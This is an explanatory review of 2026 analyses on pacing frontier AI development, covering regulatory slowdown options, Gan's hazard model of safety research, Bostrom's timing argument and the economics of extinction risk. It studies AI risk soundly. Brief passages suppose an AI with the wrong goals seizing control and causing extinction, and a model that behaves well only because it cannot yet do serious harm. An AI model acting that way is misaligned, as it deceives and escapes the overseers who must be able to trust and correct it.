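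The most detailed options come from a forecasting group, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is worth less |
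| Only older models may help with AI research | Models must have finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | Assessors have to estimate the risk, under pressure from the companies |

The group thinks the last option would be best if regulators could carry it out well. It admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, the US aviation regulator permits at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

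### Rivals and incumbents

The main objection is that anyone who slows down will lose to someone who doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem for companies. Each has a reason to keep racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. A US law could solve this among American companies, but it would not bind China.

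The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American methods and training on the output of American models. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China too. Racing might not preserve the lead, since American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. On these estimates, the United States could delay for about a year before China caught up, but a year used now would not be available later.

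Another objection is that a slowdown would favour the companies already in front, because if every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

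Karpf's objection is a reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe, and a rule that benefits a company can also protect everyone else. The objection also affects which rule to choose. According to the AI Futures Project, a minimum share of computing power would apply equally to every company, while a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. The US government already has some power over the pace. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another.

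### How Gan models the extra time

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates to work out what extra time would achieve. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. The total doubles every six months. Capability research produces stronger models, which then speed up further research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that makes all later models less dangerous. The hazard rate is

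λ = (h + k × Ḟ) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, the monthly danger from the model now in use. The step hazard, k, is the danger from each unit of capability gained, and Ḟ is the number of units gained per month. Both h and k rise as models become more capable. Every increase of 0.69 in S halves the total hazard.

If a company slows down but learns nothing about safety, S stays at zero. The company spends more months with each dangerous model, and the total step hazard stays the same, so its total risk rises.

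Gan calculates this effect for two of the AI Futures Project's options, each set to use about a year of the lead. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares of computing power raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The rule about older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the time it adds comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

An early pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause and quadruples in a year, so the company then moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it otherwise would have. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to X (the cumulative risk) during the pause but subtracts 0.201 afterwards, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the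 risk.

This result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If faster progress makes each step more dangerous, the rush after the pause could cancel the benefit. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement collapsed, large amounts of unused computing power could be available for a very fast advance.

### How much safety research has to achieve

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to limit the monthly hazard to about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total, and to delay any level of capability by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake.

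Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it under the limit. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.

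The work would fit into 30 months even if safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30). If it were any less productive, no policy could keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, a company that slowed down just enough to stay under the limit would use up 25 months of lead. At a quarter, it would use up 52 months.

In practice the company needs more than the minimum, because it also has to develop the stronger models. Gan's safest policy therefore starts by putting all computing power into safety research for 12 months. The company then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. Safety research gets the rest, and customers get nothing for 30 months.

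This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two. Under Gan's other policies, customers lose less, but safety research has to be more productive.

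| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises, relative to Gan's assumption | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the limit from month 13 at the assumed productivity | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
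| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The limit on monthly risk does not by itself keep the total risk low. A company could stay just under the limit for all 30 months and still have a 77% total chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The low figures in the table come from the safety research, which keeps the monthly risk far below the limit most of the time. A regulator who wants a low total risk would do better to limit it directly.

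### When to use the time

In Gan's scenario, an extra month of ordinary safety research reduces risk most at the beginning and increases it after about month 16. At the start, waiting adds almost no risk, and the knowledge gained protects every later model. Although three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, each month of waiting near the end adds a lot of risk because the model in use by then is already dangerous.

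The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research and governing the technology. Gan tests this idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of what people learn at the start no longer applies to the final models. The best time for a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9, but waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. If only one assumption holds, the best time is within about two months of the start.

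### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan's main inputs are one group's judgements rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project gave the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. It also guessed that a good system of risk limits would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that improvement as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that, for that to happen, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

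Other people give much lower risks. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it between 5% and 10%. Suppose full speed carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, while the limit and the productivity of research stayed the same. The final hazard would then be about 12 times the limit instead of 57. Safety research would need to halve the hazard only about 3.6 times, which takes 10.5 months, so research 0.35 times as productive as assumed might be enough.

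The scenario also assumes that companies comply, that auditors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the final model exists. Telling safety research from capability research is hard, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two. It therefore wants companies to publish the work that counts towards their safety share. If a company used this share to improve its models, its competitors could use the results for free.

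### Whose lives count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds a much weaker case for delay, because he counts only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure the diseases that kill most of them. He compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If AI goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the chance of disaster is p, launching the AI now gives people an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%.

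Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk, because the choice is rarely between building advanced AI now and never building it. The table uses his life expectancy figures and assumes that the risk falls by the same percentage every year.

| How much the risk falls each year | Best delay if launching today carries a 5% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 26 years |
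| 10% | None | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher initial risk justifies a longer wait. But at an initial risk of 50%, an early launch is favoured when safety progress is very slow, because people die during a wait that barely reduces the risk. It is also favoured when progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low enough to launch.

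The result changes if the aim is to avoid an existential catastrophe. The risk of waiting is then that something else destroys humanity first, and deaths from old age no longer count. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, that successful AI would end it, and that safety research cuts the risk from AI, initially 50%, by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about 38 years instead of 9, and the risk from AI would have fallen to about 0.9%, compared with 19% after 9 years. Bostrom wrote in a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned an analysis of this kind but set it aside to avoid making the paper even longer.

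In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to quickly reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) and then pause for between a few months and a few years before releasing it widely. Safety progress may be fastest just after people first have AGI, because researchers can then study the real system. Whether to extend the pause would depend on the results of tests run during it. The AI Futures Project also prefers a late slowdown, but Bostrom's policy depends on competitors allowing the leader to pause when the potential gains are largest.

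The mathematician Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Other readers objected to the 97% figure because they took it as an endorsement of gambling with everyone's life. The calculation shows only where average life expectancy breaks even. Many people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and when Bostrom allows for this kind of caution, the best delays become longer. He also notes that people disagree for good reasons, since someone old or seriously ill has less time to wait than someone young and healthy.

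Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of extinction, but on behalf of humanity as a whole. They imagine a planner deciding whether to adopt AI that would let the economy grow as fast as the supply of computers and robots, but might turn against people. A planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely, and might give up the technology altogether if the risk could not be eliminated.

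The planner's caution comes from the same feature that made richer societies buy more safety. If there is a limit to how much consumption can add to well-being, no amount of wealth can make up for a substantial chance of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner accepts the gamble only if there is no such limit, and even then would pay a lot to reduce the risk. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

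They also consider cases in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control and causes extinction much later, perhaps after gaining a new ability. Gan's main scenario excludes this danger by assuming that the risk ends with the final model. If the danger continues, safety knowledge gained late in development is worth more than Gan's main figures imply, because it keeps protecting people afterwards.

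### How productive is safety research?

Gan and Bostrom both find that the value of delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan notes that nobody has measured this rate. The available figures are assumptions, and they vary widely.

In the 2015 model on GiveWell's site, 20 years of research would halve the risk from AI. McAleese assumed in 2022 that a year would lower it from 50% to 49%. In both cases, the hazard falls by about 3% a year. Gan's figure of 8.3% a month is equivalent to 64% a year. The 5.8 halvings that take 17 months in Gan's scenario would take nearly 50 years at 3% a year, even with all computing power devoted to safety.

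Some of this difference is reasonable. The older figures describe human researchers working on systems much weaker than the ones they were worried about. Gan's figure describes a period when AI can already do all of a software engineer's job and companies have far more computing power. Amodei similarly argues that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety research. These are good reasons to expect faster progress than in 2015 or 2022, but a regulator can't tell from them whether the rate is 64% a year, 45% (below which no policy can satisfy both of Gan's promises) or 10%.

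To measure how much safety research reduces risk, researchers would need to estimate how dangerous a model is before and after they apply a new method. Counting safety papers or solved problems would not be enough, because many results may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Researchers do not yet have even the first estimate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a report on risks at leading AI companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no numerical estimates of risk.

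Researchers would also need to know whether a method that works on today's models will work on stronger ones. In Gan's scenario, if half of the early knowledge stops applying by the end, learning first can't satisfy both promises at the assumed productivity. Companies could begin to test this by developing a safety method on an older model and measuring how well it works on a newer one. But the newer model would still be weaker than the models that worry people most, and it might behave well only because it couldn't do serious harm.

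The AI Futures Project suggests a trial in which companies devote between 5% and 20% of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. The trial could show how much more researchers achieve with more computing power. Gan's calculations suggest this information would be valuable. A regulator who could rule out only productivity below 0.69 times the assumed level would have to ask customers to give up 13% of five years' services, but this would fall to 4.1% if the evidence ruled out anything below the assumed level itself.
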